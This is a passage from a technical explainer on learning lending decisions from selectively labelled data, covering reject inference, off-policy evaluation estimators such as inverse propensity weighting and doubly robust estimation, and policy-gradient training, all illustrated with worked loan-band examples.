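Let a be the share of good payers whom the officer accepts, and b the share of would-be defaulters. Dividing 50.4% by a gives the share of account holders who would repay, dividing 3.2% by b gives the share who would default, and these two shares must add up to 100%. The second row gives another equation with the same a and b, because the officer does not know who has an account. The only solution is a = 60% and b = 20%. The lender can then work out that 74% of the whole band would repay, compared with 90% of its accepted members.

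If savings accounts had nothing to do with repayment, the two rows would be identical and the lender would have one equation for two unknowns. The band's repayment rate could then be anywhere from 44% to 95%. A characteristic that predicts repayment only weakly is almost as bad, because the two equations are nearly identical, so small sampling errors change the solution a lot.

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found this weakness in a 2013 study he co-wrote. A German bank had received 9,780 credit applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The study used months at the current address as its shadow variable because it was the least significant predictor of acceptance among 13 characteristics. Nobody had checked whether it predicted repayment. When Bücker did, he found a test statistic of 0.33, while the usual standard is 10.

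The published estimate implied that the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for a good borrower than for a bad one with the same record. Bücker's 95% range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, and his 99% range extends down to zero. He does not guarantee that the ranges have exactly these confidence levels, but the shape of the statistical fit still shows that the data barely restrict the estimate.

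No other characteristic would have worked. The four that might not have influenced acceptance predicted repayment too weakly, with statistics of at most 3.0. Only the credit bureau score met the standard, at 16.8, but the bank relied heavily on it in deciding whom to accept. Bücker found the same problem in 1.8 million applications to the American lender Lending Club.

He also explains why we should expect this. A bank builds its scorecard to predict default, so the scorecard uses every characteristic that helps. If a characteristic changes the score, it changes the chance of acceptance and cannot be a shadow variable. A useful shadow variable would have to predict default in a way that the scorecard misses. The scorecard might miss it because it cannot represent the relationship, such as an interaction between two characteristics, or because the bank built the scorecard for a different outcome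 or population. In Bücker's simulations, a characteristic that the scorecard used only in part was no better than one it used fully.

The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so the few new customers it accepted would have to represent the whole group. Restricting the analysis to existing customers would make the estimates more reliable but leave out all 3,872 new customers, who are the main reason to attempt reject inference.

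### Learning from lenient decision-makers

Different officers in the same organisation often treat similar cases differently, and a case that one officer refuses may get a label from another. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this in 2017 to compare algorithms with judges in bail cases. Their method, called contraction, works when chance determines which judge hears a case:

1. Take the most lenient judge, who releases, say, 90 of every 100 defendants.
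2. Use the algorithm to rank those 90 by risk.
3. Remove the riskiest 20, leaving 70 releases.
4. Compare the failures among these 70 with the failures under a judge who releases 70 of every 100.

The outcomes of all 70 are on record, so none has to be guessed. Evaluations using contraction showed that algorithms could outperform some judges. But contraction can evaluate only rules stricter than the most lenient judge, so it cannot show whether the 10 defendants that judge detained would have been safe to release.

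*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and gives the idea a formal basis by treating the assignment of cases as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects who gets a label but not what the outcome would be. The consequences are easiest to see in lending. Suppose a lender assigns band B's applicants at random to two officers:

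| Officer | Accepted | Accepted and repaid | Accepted and defaulted | Possible repayment rate of the whole band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 34% | 6% | 34% to 94% |
| Lenient | 80% | 64% | 16% | 64% to 84% |

The lower end of each range assumes that everyone the officer refused would have defaulted, and the upper end assumes that they would all have repaid. Because assignment was random, both ranges describe the same population, so the lender can use the narrower one.

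If the lenient officer also accepts everybody whom the strict officer would accept, the two disagree about 40 of every 100 applicants in the band, and 30 of those 40 repay. That rate of 75% is above the cost of 0.7, so the strict officer should become more lenient. The lender learns this without making any extra loans, but it still knows nothing about the 20% of the band whom both officers refuse.

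*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests filling even that gap by recording a bad outcome for any kind of case that experts consistently refuse. This may be sensible when doctors all recognise a hopeless prognosis, but it is dangerous when the experts share a prejudice, because the model then learns the prejudice as fact and no later data can correct it.

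### Deciding with a range

With the officers' range of 64% to 84% for band B, accepting the whole band could lose 0.06 per loan or earn 0.14.

A lender that maximises its guaranteed profit would refuse band B, because accepting it could lose money. This rule lends to a group only if the bottom of the group's range is above the cost. The bottom is 0% for a group with no labels, so the rule would refuse that group forever. A lender that minimises its largest possible regret would instead accept band B on the same data, because refusing could forgo 0.14 per applicant and accepting could lose only 0.06.

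Stronger assumptions narrow the range. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) assumes that, among people with the same record, the odds of a good outcome differ between labelled and unlabelled cases by at most a factor Γ. If half of the labelled cases are good and Γ is 2, between a third and two thirds of the unlabelled ones are good. Lending to the applicants refused by the interviewing officer at least breaks even if the accepted applicants' odds of repaying are no more than 2.4 times theirs. The ratio is actually 3.3. The lender cannot learn this from its records, but it can ask its officers whether interviews could plausibly separate good and bad borrowers well enough to make the ratio exceed 2.4.

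*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that labels are also missing for borrowers who turn down the terms a lender offers, probably for private reasons that also affect repayment.

Bücker applied a similar limit to the German bank's existing customers, allowing a good applicant to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one with the same record. Of the nine scorecard coefficients that looked statistically significant among accepted borrowers, only one, for the lowest credit bureau class, kept its sign throughout its 95% range. For three of the nine, the range included zero even before he allowed any such difference, because estimates for all applicants are less certain than estimates for borrowers.

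Knowing only a range for a rule's error rates can still be enough to improve the rule. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that, if the observed data show the current algorithm to be inefficient, then whatever the missing labels are, the same alternative algorithm makes fewer errors for both of two groups without widening the gap between their acceptance rates.

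### Retraining with a worst-case loss

Valdrighi and colleagues build a range into a predictor's training. They start from the two-point example described earlier, in which retraining on borrowers pushes the model's single parameter θ to its limit B, although the right value is 0.

Their method keeps the ordinary loss for accepted applicants. For a refused applicant with record x, the lender knows only that the repayment probability lies between l and u. Write ℓ(x, 1) for the loss if the applicant would repay, ℓ(x, 0) for the loss if not, and Δ for the difference ℓ(x, 1) − ℓ(x, 0). If the true probability is p, the expected loss is ℓ(x, 0) + pΔ. This is a straight line in p, so its largest value is at l or u. The worst-case loss is a smooth version of that maximum:

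ℓ(x, 0) + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

It is at most 0.69 above the exact maximum and is easy to minimise by gradient descent.

In the two-point example, a lender that knows nothing about the refused applicants sets l = 0 and u = 1. The next update then gives θ = 0.105, which is close to the right answer, instead of B. But the lender still refuses 90% of applicants, as it does at any positive θ, so a good approximation to the best predictor can lead to the worst decisions. If the lender knew that at least one in nine refused applicants would repay, the update would give θ = 0, and everyone would get a loan.

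Valdrighi and colleagues prove that one update with the worst-case loss ends within a bounded distance of the update with all labels. For logistic regression, the bound is

(R/γ) · E[(1 − O)(u − l)]

where O is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for the others, R is the largest size of a record, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves. The bound shrinks when the lender refuses fewer people or knows more about those it refuses.

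They narrow the ranges by assuming that similar people repay at similar rates. If the repayment probability changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two records, labels for accepted applicants limit the possible repayment rates of similar refused applicants. Suppose L is 0.15 and borrowers near the cut-off repay 80% of the time. Applicants half a unit below them must repay between 72.5% and 87.5% of the time. If the cost is 0.7, even a lender that insists on a guaranteed profit could accept them. Their loans would produce new labels, and the lender could repeat the step with applicants further below the cut-off.

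The weak point is L. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that a lender with a fixed threshold cannot determine it from accepted cases alone, because repayment could change more abruptly among refused applicants. They estimated L from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants and got 0.287 when the true value was 0.15, but this lender cannot accept applicants at random. A credit expert might supply a cautious value instead.

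### When the population responds

The discussion so far assumes that the lender's decisions do not change the applicants. Researchers call it performative prediction when a deployed model changes the population. Applicants may alter their records to get approved without becoming better borrowers, or a loan may change a borrower's finances for better or worse.

With full labels, a lender can handle this by retraining on the newest data each round. If the population responds weakly enough, the model converges to a stable point, where it is the best predictor for the population it produces. The condition is that η, a number that grows with the strength of the response, is below 1. The stable model may not be optimal, because a different model might produce a better population.

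Selective labels add an error at every round. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if each update with the worst-case loss lands within κ of the update with full labels, the model eventually stays within κ/(1 − η) of the stable point. This bound is 2κ when η = 0.5 and 10κ when η = 0.9. The theorem does not guarantee that the model converges.

The method was tested in a simulated lending market based on real credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The lender accepted anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 50%. Credit scores rose for people likely to repay and fell for the others. Training penalised differences in average scores between Black and white applicants.

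- The worst-case method came closest to the stable point and nearly matched the loss of a lender that saw every label.
- Adding data from the previous two rounds to the latest accepted cases hardly helped.
- A method that requires every applicant to have some chance of acceptance diverged.
- Setting L up to 50% too high or too low left the loss at 0.336.

When the population responded more strongly, a rival method that repeatedly fills in the missing labels with its own predictions also matched the full-label loss, though its parameters were further from the stable point. By the end, the estimated range for refused applicants averaged 16% to 24%, so most of them seem to have been bad risks at a 50% cut-off. The experiment was therefore an easy test of the lender's decisions, and it gives little evidence about a lender that wrongly refuses a group like band B.

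There is evidence that scores change behaviour. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, used an American scoring rule that counts several credit inquiries within 14 days as one, so two people with nearly the same history can get different scores if one's inquiries fall just inside the window and the other's just outside. An extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. It had no effect on default among people with clean records, but among those with past black marks it raised default by 3.2 percentage points over two years. At least 13% of the relationship between scores and default in this group was self-fulfilling.

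A low score can thus help cause the default that seems to justify it. Duarte and Fonseca show that a scorer who wants accurate forecasts has a reason to limit such defaults. A scorer who wants only to separate defaulters from non-defaulters does not, because defaults that the score caused count in its favour. This effect also means that a lender with selective labels may have old repayment records that describe people as they were before its own decisions changed them.

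### What can be observed after a refusal

Sometimes an outcome exists that the decision-maker did not record. A lender can buy credit bureau data on how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, and a hospital can link its records to those of other hospitals. Such data cost money, so it helps to know which labels to look for. Mansouri's rule ranks the unlabelled cases by how uncertain the outcome is and how much it would change the loss, relative to the price of the label. He tested it on loans with known repayments by hiding some of the repayment outcomes. Using the rule to recover about 16% of the hidden labels removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the model's worst errors, compared with 16% when he chose the labels at random.

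Financial markets are the easiest case because an asset's price is public whether or not a trader buys it. Kamat (2026), in *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, followed the prices of crypto tokens that an automated trading system had rejected on a decentralised exchange. The dataset contains 2,997 rejections of 457 tokens and 67,000 price observations, collected over less than nine days.

Even here, only 48.55% of the rejections have a matching price record. Kamat first attributed the gaps to the sampling method, but corrected that explanation in October 2026. The tracker had started late and missed 731 rejections. It also could follow only one rejection of each token at a time, and it stopped tracking the earlier rejection whenever the system turned the same token down again. Starting the tracker before the first decision and keeping a separate record for each rejection would avoid both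 problems.

The later price also does not show exactly what a rejected trade would have earned, because a real purchase might have moved the market or failed to go through. Credit bureau data have a similar limitation, since they cover only refused applicants who found another lender, and those people may have borrowed a different amount at a different interest rate.

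## Estimating a policy's utility from past decisions

A lender that has explored holds some repayment records from every band, and it can know how likely it was to accept each applicant. It can use these records and probabilities to estimate what a different policy would have earned on the same applicants, without deploying that policy. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation.

### Inverse propensity weighting

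The oldest method gives each loan a weight that makes up for the similar applicants whom the lender refused. If the lender accepted somebody with probability 0.2, that loan counts five times. Let d be 1 for an accepted applicant and 0 for a refused one. Over n applicants, the estimated utility of a new policy π is

û(π) = (1/n) · Σ d · [π(x) / π₀(x)] · (y − c)

The sum runs over all applicants, but refused ones add zero, so the calculation never needs their missing outcomes. Among applicants with record x, d equals 1 with probability π₀(x). The average value of a term is therefore

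E[ d · π(x)/π₀(x) · (y − c) ] = E[ π₀(x) · π(x)/π₀(x) · (p(x) − c) ] = E[ π(x) · (p(x) − c) ] = u(π)

The old policy cancels out and leaves the utility. The algebra needs three conditions:

- The lender knows the propensities. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) recommends recording them while the old system is running. A lender that failed to do so can fit a model of its own past decisions, but any error in that model ends up in the weights.
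- The old policy gave a positive chance to everybody whom the new policy might accept. An exploring policy meets this condition for any new policy.
- No hidden information influenced both the old decision and the outcome.

Breaking the second condition produces no warning. If the lender never lent to band C and evaluates the rule "accept A and C", the sum contains no loans to C. The estimate is 0.125, as if band C broke even, but the rule earns 0.065. Douglas and colleagues show that, in general, the estimate leaves out whatever the new policy would have earned from actions the old one never took.

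A lender can partly check the first condition by adding up 1/π₀ for the accepted applicants in each band, which should give roughly the number of applicants in that band. If the records give band B a propensity of 0.25 when the true one was 0.2, the sum over its 600 loans is 2,400, but the lender knows that the band had 3,000 applicants.

### Ten thousand applicants

Suppose the old policy accepted everyone in band A and accepted bands B and C with probability 0.2. The lender now wants to know what the rule "accept A and B" would earn. With the expected number of loans and repayments in each band, the calculation is:

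| Band | Applicants | Loans | Repaid | Profit on loans | Weight | Weighted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,750 | 1,250 | 1 | 1,250 |
| B | 3,000 | 600 | 444 | 24 | 5 | 120 |
| C | 2,000 | 400 | 160 | −120 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the total of 1,370 by the 10,000 applicants gives 0.137, the true utility. We can use the same loans to evaluate other rules by changing the weights. For "accept everyone", band C also gets a weight of 5, and the estimate falls to 0.077, which is correct.

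In practice the number of repayments varies by chance. The variance of one applicant's term is E[π(x)²/π₀(x) · (y − c)²] − u(π)², which is 0.327 here, so the standard error over 10,000 applicants is about 0.006. Almost all of this error comes from band B, whose contribution of 0.012 has a standard error of about 0.005.

If the old policy had accepted band B with probability 0.02, the lender would have only about 60 loans, each with a weight of 50. Replacing one repayment with a default would then move the estimate by 0.005, and the standard error of band B's contribution would be 0.017, too large to reliably detect the gain of 0.012. The variance grows without limit as propensities approach zero, so the choice of exploration probabilities matters a great deal.

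### Divide by applicants, not by loans

The formula in the founding paper differs from the one above. Kilbertus and colleagues equate the utility with the average of the weighted profits over the distribution that the old policy induces, which contains only accepted cases. That distribution already includes a division by the overall acceptance rate, so the average is too large by a factor of one over that rate. Their formula for the gradient also divides by the number of accepted cases.

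In the example the old policy made 6,000 loans, so dividing by loans instead of applicants would give 1,370/6,000 = 0.228 instead of 0.137. The old policy earned 0.115 per applicant, so the lender would expect the new rule to double its profit, when the real improvement is 19%.

On one dataset, the mistake multiplies every utility estimate by the same number, so it does not change how policies rank, but it matters once the objective includes a fairness penalty. Kilbertus and colleagues subtract (λ/2) times the squared difference between two groups' benefits, where a group's benefit is, in the simplest case, the share of its members whom the policy accepts. Their formula divides each group's figure by that group's own past acceptance rate.

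Suppose the old policy accepted 50% of men and 25% of women, and a new policy would accept half of each group. The formula gives 0.5/0.5 = 1 for men and 0.5/0.25 = 2 for women, so the new policy gets a penalty even though it accepts both groups at the same rate. The old policy gets 1 for both groups and no penalty. Training with this penalty would therefore push the new policy towards the old ratio between men's and women's acceptance rates. If both groups had the same past acceptance rate of 60%, the formula would still inflate the estimates by a factor of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. That factor is squared in the penalty but not in the utility, so λ would act as if it were 1.67 times as large.

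The reported fairness gaps do not depend on this formula, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured them on a separate test set. However, the policies they trained with a penalty may depend on it.

The remedy is to divide by the number of applicants, or by the number in each group if the objective compares groups. The lender does not need weights to estimate acceptance rates, because it can apply the new policy to the records of everybody who applied and count the acceptances. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) defines the acceptance gap over all applicants in this way. It also criticises the earlier method for weighting the whole objective, including the fairness term, because the extra weights can add variance.

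Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend the correct average over labelled and unlabelled cases to a population that differs from the old one. Each loan gets a further weight, the share of such applicants in the new population divided by their share in the old. If the lender opens a branch in a town where the three bands make up 30%, 50% and 20% of applicants, it multiplies band A's loans by 0.6 and band B's by 1.67. "Accept A and B" would earn 0.095 there if each band repays as often as before. They wrote the method for a predictor's loss, but profit can replace the loss. On records of intensive-care patients, their estimates followed the true loss more closely than estimates from methods that corrected only for the missing labels or only for the change of population.

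### Clipping the weights

The simplest way to deal with huge weights is to cap them. A clipped estimate replaces the propensity π₀(x) with max(π₀(x), τ), where τ is a floor. If band B's propensity was 0.02, a floor of 0.1 gives its loans a weight of 10 instead of 50. The standard error of the band's contribution falls from 0.017 to 0.003, but the average estimate falls from 0.012 to 0.0024.

Clipping reduces the typical error, which combines bias and noise, from 0.017 to 0.010. But it divides both the estimated gain and its standard error by five, so the gain is still 0.7 standard errors from zero, and the lender knows no more than before about whether to accept band B.

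The bias pulls the estimated profit of each rarely accepted band towards zero. In *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, Aouali and Sakhi (2026) derive the policy that maximises the clipped estimate with unlimited data, and find that it favours actions the old policy took often, even if they are worse. The lender is partly protected because a refusal always earns exactly zero. Shrinking a band's estimated profit towards zero cannot change its sign, so the right decision for each band stays the same.

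The same problem arises when a rule must treat several bands alike. Suppose the old policy accepted band B with probability 0.2 and band C with probability 0.02, and the new rule cannot tell them apart. With a floor of 0.1, band B's estimated gain stays at 0.012, but band C's estimated loss shrinks from 0.060 to 0.012. Lending to both appears to break even, when it would lose 0.048 per applicant.

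### Self-normalisation

Another remedy divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. In *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, Khan and Ugander (2021) use an example of ten people, all with an outcome of 1, to show why this can help. The first person has a one in 100,000 chance of being observed, and each of the others has a one in two chance. If four of the other nine are observed, the ordinary estimate of the average is 0.8. If the first person is observed as well, it jumps to about 10,000. The self-normalised estimate is 1 in both cases, because each observed person's weight is added to both the numerator and the denominator.

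Self-normalising introduces a bias that disappears as the data grow, and it does not always reduce the variance. Khan and Ugander repeat the conventional advice that it is preferable when outcomes and propensities are negatively correlated. For a sensible lender the correlation is positive, since the lender has mostly accepted the people who earn it money. In the example with 10,000 applicants, dividing by the sum of 1/π₀ over accepted applicants raises the standard error slightly, from 0.0057 to 0.0059.

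The lender must also divide by the right sum of weights. If it adds up the weights π/π₀ of accepted applicants only, this sum estimates how many people the new policy would accept, and the result is profit per loan. That is 0.25 for "accept A" and 0.171 for "accept A and B", so the lender would choose "accept A", even though it earns less in total. The usual formula avoids this by treating refusal as an action and including its weight in the sum, but a lender that has deleted refused applicants from its log cannot apply it.

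A related failure appears when the estimate guides the search for a new policy. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes this for policies that spread probability over a continuous range. Moving probability outside the range that the old policy covered shrinks the sum of weights, which raises the estimated value even though nothing in the data supports the move.

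Jeunen and Gupta (2026) proved in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that another correction does at least as well as self-normalising in large samples. It subtracts a constant β from every profit before weighting and adds β back afterwards. Self-normalising behaves like this correction with β set to the policy's own value, here 0.137, which is usually not the best choice. The best β is the covariance between the weights and the weighted profits, divided by the variance of the weights. Khan and Ugander had already derived the same correction in a different way, for data with missing outcomes.

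For this lender the best β is 0.024, and it lowers the variance by less than half a per cent. The correction helps more when the old and new policies differ a lot and profits are far from zero. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a convenient default for very small samples.

### The direct method

The direct method uses no weights. The lender fits a predictor p̂ to its loans, applies it to everybody who applied, and computes

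(1/n) · Σ π(x) · (p̂(x) − c)

It gives an estimate even for bands with no loans, which is useful but risky. For example, with the logistic curve fitted to band A alone, it would estimate that accepting everyone earns 0.198, when the true figure is 0.077.

The direct method does not reduce the noise if the predictor keeps a separate repayment rate for each band. With 60 loans to band B, the standard error of the band's contribution is 0.017, the same as with weighting, because both methods rely on the same 60 outcomes. The direct method is less noisy only when the model uses loans to one band to learn about another, and its estimate is then only as accurate as the assumed link between the bands. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) add in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that the model is fitted without regard to the policy being evaluated. In the example, 5,000 of the 6,000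 loans went to band A, so a simple model will mostly fit band A, although the decision in doubt is about band B.

The method can also fail with plenty of data if the model lacks a variable that drove the old decisions. Suppose half of band B's applicants have a savings account and repay 84% of the time, and the other half repay 64%. The old policy accepted the first half with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.1. A model without the savings variable is fitted to borrowers who mostly have accounts, so it estimates that the band repays 79% of the time instead of 74%. If the two rates were 76% and 56%, the model would estimate 71% instead of 66%, and predict a profit where the lender would make a loss. Weighting gives the right answer without the variable, as long as the lender recorded the propensity it actually used for each applicant.

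*Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues, 2025) describes a live case from the advertising company Criteo, whose system chooses the size of the product grid in web banners. For privacy reasons, the company wanted a model that used fewer facts about the user and the page. These facts can change the chance of a click a hundredfold, whereas a good choice of grid size typically less than doubles it, so the effect of a missing fact can easily outweigh the effect of the grid size.

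In a live test, a direct model refitted on the reduced set of facts kept 92–95% of the original model's clicks. Gilotte and colleagues then used the same facts to train a model to tell the design that led to a click from one drawn at random from the old policy for the same page and user. This model kept 98–99%, so most of the direct model's lost clicks were due to its confusion of page effects with design effects rather than to the missing information.

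The experiment also tested how well weighting estimates a policy's utility. The weighted estimates for the two reduced models were 94% and 99%, in line with the live results. For the new method with every fact included, the weighted estimate was 101.5% and the live result was 100.4–100.5%, so weighting correctly indicated a gain but overestimated its size.

### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses weighting to correct the model's errors:

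(1/n) · Σ π(x) · [ p̂(x) − c + (d/π₀(x)) · (y − p̂(x)) ]

Suppose the model predicts a 68% repayment rate for band B. The direct method then estimates the band's contribution as −0.006. For the 600 loans to the band, the model predicted 408 repayments, but the lender received 444. The 36 extra repayments, each with a weight of 5, add 180/10,000 = 0.018, so the corrected contribution is 0.012.

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the propensities are right. Dudík and colleagues show that its bias for each kind of applicant is the model's error times (1 − the true propensity divided by the recorded one). If the lender recorded 0.25 for band B when the true propensity was 0.2, the doubly robust estimate is 0.0036 too low, while the direct method's estimate is 0.018 too low.

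In this case, the plain weighting estimate would be only 0.0024 too low. Its bias is proportional to the true profit per loan, 0.04, whereas the doubly robust bias is proportional to the model's error, 0.06. A model therefore reduces the bias only if its error is smaller than the true profit. This is hard to achieve near the cut-off, where profits are close to zero.

Dudík and colleagues split the variance into parts, and the part that comes from the randomness of repayment is the same for weighting and for the doubly robust estimator. A good model removes only the part that comes from the size of the expected profit. For "accept A and B", even a perfect model would cut the variance by less than 1%. A model would help more if loans differed greatly in size, because it could then predict much of the variation in profit. *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood*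 (2026) notes that, with a correct model, the doubly robust estimator reaches the lowest error theoretically possible in large samples. That error is still large near the cut-off.

Dudík and colleagues compared the methods on nine public classification datasets of 214 to 20,000 examples. They knew every correct answer, so they could calculate a classifier's true error rate. They then hid the result of every choice except one picked at random for each example, and repeated the estimation 500 times. The direct method with a linear model was badly biased. The other two methods were unbiased, and the doubly robust one had the smaller typical error. Dudík and colleagues fitted the model on separate data, which matters because a model that has already seen an outcome will seem to need less correction than it does.

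The doubly robust estimator still divides by the propensity, so small propensities cause the same noise as before, and engineers often clip them here too. The table compares the methods for band B with a propensity of 0.02, a floor of 0.1 and the model that predicts 68%. The true contribution is 0.012.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
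| Clipped weighting | 0.0024 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Direct method | −0.006 | Close to 0 | 0.018 |
| Doubly robust | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Clipped doubly robust | −0.0024 | 0.003 | 0.015 |

Clipped weighting has the smallest typical error, and its average has the right sign. The clipped doubly robust estimate has the wrong sign because clipping pulls it towards the model's prediction instead of towards zero. More applicants would not correct the sign. Only the two unclipped estimates in the table that use weights approach 0.012 as data accumulate.

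### Hidden information

None of these methods works if the old decisions depended on something outside the record. In the example where the officer interviews band B, the weights add up correctly, but the accepted half repays 85% of the time. Weighting therefore estimates the band's contribution as 0.3 × (0.85 − 0.7) = 0.045, with a standard error of 0.003 over 10,000 applicants. The true contribution is 0.012, eleven standard errors lower. The doubly robust estimator gives the same wrong answer, because its model also learns the 85% rate from the accepted half.

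The lender cannot tell from the data whether this has happened, as Ulichney and Coston point out, so it has to know how it made its decisions. Douglas and colleagues note that the condition holds by construction if a computer drew a random number and nobody could overrule it. If officers could overrule the draw, the recorded propensities no longer describe who got a loan, and the lender should save the original draw and the officer's change separately.

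When human decisions produced the data, the lender can again assume a limit on the hidden influence and check whether the recommended policy changes. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) did this for Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor families, using decision trees small enough for a person to read. When no hidden influence was assumed, the recommended policy assigned no children to Head Start. When the limit was calibrated to the data, the policy assigned a clearly defined disadvantaged group to Head Start and left most other children without any programme.

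## Training a stochastic policy by gradient ascent

A lender that can estimate what any policy would earn can look for the policy with the highest estimate. With three bands and no randomness, there are only eight rules, so the lender can score them all. Real applicants differ in income, debts and credit history, so a realistic rule has weights that can take infinitely many values. Kilbertus and colleagues search among them by gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the direction reversed, so each step raises the utility instead of lowering a loss.

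Their logistic policy gives each applicant a score s, the sum of the applicant's features φ(x), each multiplied by its weight in θ. The features include a constant 1, whose weight shifts every score up or down by the same amount. The policy accepts the applicant with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

### Why the policy has to be random

With three bands, a threshold rule has a zero gradient almost everywhere, for the same reason as the decision loss. If the lender accepts every score of 0 or more, raising band B's score from −1 to −0.9 changes no decision. Under the logistic policy, the same change raises the band's chance of a loan from 26.9% to 28.9%. Utility rises by 0.0002 per applicant, so the lender can tell which way to move the score.

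If scores vary continuously, the true utility of a threshold rule has a slope, because a small shift in the cut-off adds or removes a few people. But the slope depends only on applicants exactly at the cut-off, and a sample of past loans contains almost nobody there. The profit estimated from the sample is therefore flat, except for a jump wherever the cut-off passes a borrower.

### The log-derivative trick

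Let d be 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal, and let π_θ(d | x) be the probability that the policy makes decision d given x. The gradient of the utility, ∇u, follows in four steps.

1. Utility is the average over applicants of Σ π_θ(d | x) · d · (p(x) − c), where the sum runs over the two decisions. Only π_θ depends on the weights, so the gradient replaces π_θ with ∇π_θ.
2. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π_θ = ∇π_θ / π_θ, and therefore ∇π_θ = π_θ · ∇log π_θ.
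3. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over decisions that the policy itself would draw: ∇u = E[ d · (p(x) − c) · ∇log π_θ(d | x) ].
4. The outcomes come from loans that an older policy π₀ made, so each loan needs the usual weight of one over its propensity.

A past loan with outcome y therefore contributes

d · (y − c) / π₀(x) · ∇log π_θ(d | x)

where d is now a decision that the computer draws on paper from the new policy. Nobody acts on it. Refused applicants contribute zero, and the lender divides the total by the number of applicants.

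The second step is the log-derivative trick. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists several names for the resulting method, including the score function estimator, the likelihood ratio method and REINFORCE, Williams's 1992 name for it. REINFORCE is best known from reinforcement learning, where a program may take many actions before it learns whether they worked. A loan application needs only one decision, so Kilbertus and colleagues describe their version as REINFORCE with a horizon of one.

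### One borrower's effect on the weights

For the logistic policy, ∇log σ(s) equals (1 − σ(s)) · φ(x). Consider a borrower with a score of −1, whom the lender accepted with probability 0.27, and suppose the weights have not changed since. If the paper decision is to accept, the loan moves the weights by (y − 0.7) × 0.73 / 0.27 times the borrower's features:

- +0.82 times the features if the borrower repaid
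- −1.90 times the features if the borrower defaulted

The lender could instead treat σ(s) as a predicted probability of repayment and train it by maximising log-likelihood, which is the same as minimising log loss. The update is then the features multiplied by y − σ(s), which is +0.73 for a repayment and −0.27 for a default.

The utility updates cancel when 70% of such borrowers repay, because 0.7 × 0.82 is about equal to 0.3 × 1.90. The score rises if more repay and falls if fewer do. The log-likelihood updates cancel when 27% repay, which is the rate the model currently predicts. A default therefore counts more than twice as much as a repayment in utility training, but only about a third as much in log-likelihood training at this score.

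The table shows both methods applied to the three-band lender, where each band has its own score (2, −1 and −2, as before). The gradients are averages over all applicants.

| Band | Score now | Chance of a loan now | Utility gradient | Score where utility training ends | Likelihood gradient | Score where likelihood training ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 88% | +0.013 | +∞ | +0.030 | 2.94 |
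| B | −1 | 27% | +0.002 | +∞ | +0.038 | 1.05 |
| C | −2 | 12% | −0.006 | −∞ | +0.007 | −0.41 |

Likelihood training raises band C's score because the model predicts 12% repayment and the true rate is 40%. The score stops at −0.41, far below the 0.85 that corresponds to a 70% prediction, so a threshold rule refuses the band. Both methods end up accepting bands A and B. When every band has labels and its own score, utility training does not produce a better final rule.

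Utility training is also noisier than likelihood training at the start. Loans to band B earn 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the lender needs hundreds of loans before the updates reliably point upwards. Likelihood training quickly raises its prediction from 27%, which is far too low. It is hard to tell whether the true rate is above 70%, but this matters for likelihood training only when its prediction gets close to that figure.

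The methods can reach different rules when bands share weights. Suppose each band's score is a single credit feature times a weight of 1, plus a constant of −1, and the feature equals 3, 0 and −1 for bands A, B and C. A utility step with a learning rate of 1 raises the constant by 0.009 and the weight by 0.046. This raises band A's score by 0.146 and band B's by 0.009, and lowers band C's by 0.036. Most of the movement comes from loans to band A, although the lender is undecided only about band B.

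### The paper decision is unnecessary

Drawing a hypothetical decision adds noise and no information. With two possible decisions and a refusal that earns zero, the lender can multiply by the probability of acceptance instead. The borrower with a score of −1 then always changes the weights, by +0.22 for a repayment or −0.51 for a default. With drawn decisions, the same borrower changes them by +0.82 or −1.90, but only on 27% of the draws. The average change is the same, but drawing decisions gives about 3.7 times the variance at an acceptance probability of 0.27 and about 50 times at 0.02. Fresh draws at every step average out part of the excess.

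Some problems do require sampling. *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (Yiepnou and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses the same gradient to train logistic and neural-network policies for university admissions. The utility of a cohort is the logarithm of its total grades in each course, summed over courses, minus a cost per admitted student, so a second strong mathematician adds less than the first. A hundred applicants can form 2^100 cohorts, too many to sum over, so the method has to sample some of them. It also takes outcomes from a model fitted to admitted students, whereas Kilbertus and colleagues weight the observed outcomes.

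### Algorithm 1: deploy, learn, redeploy

Kilbertus and colleagues put the gradient inside a loop, which they call Consequential Learning:

1. Choose starting weights θ₀.
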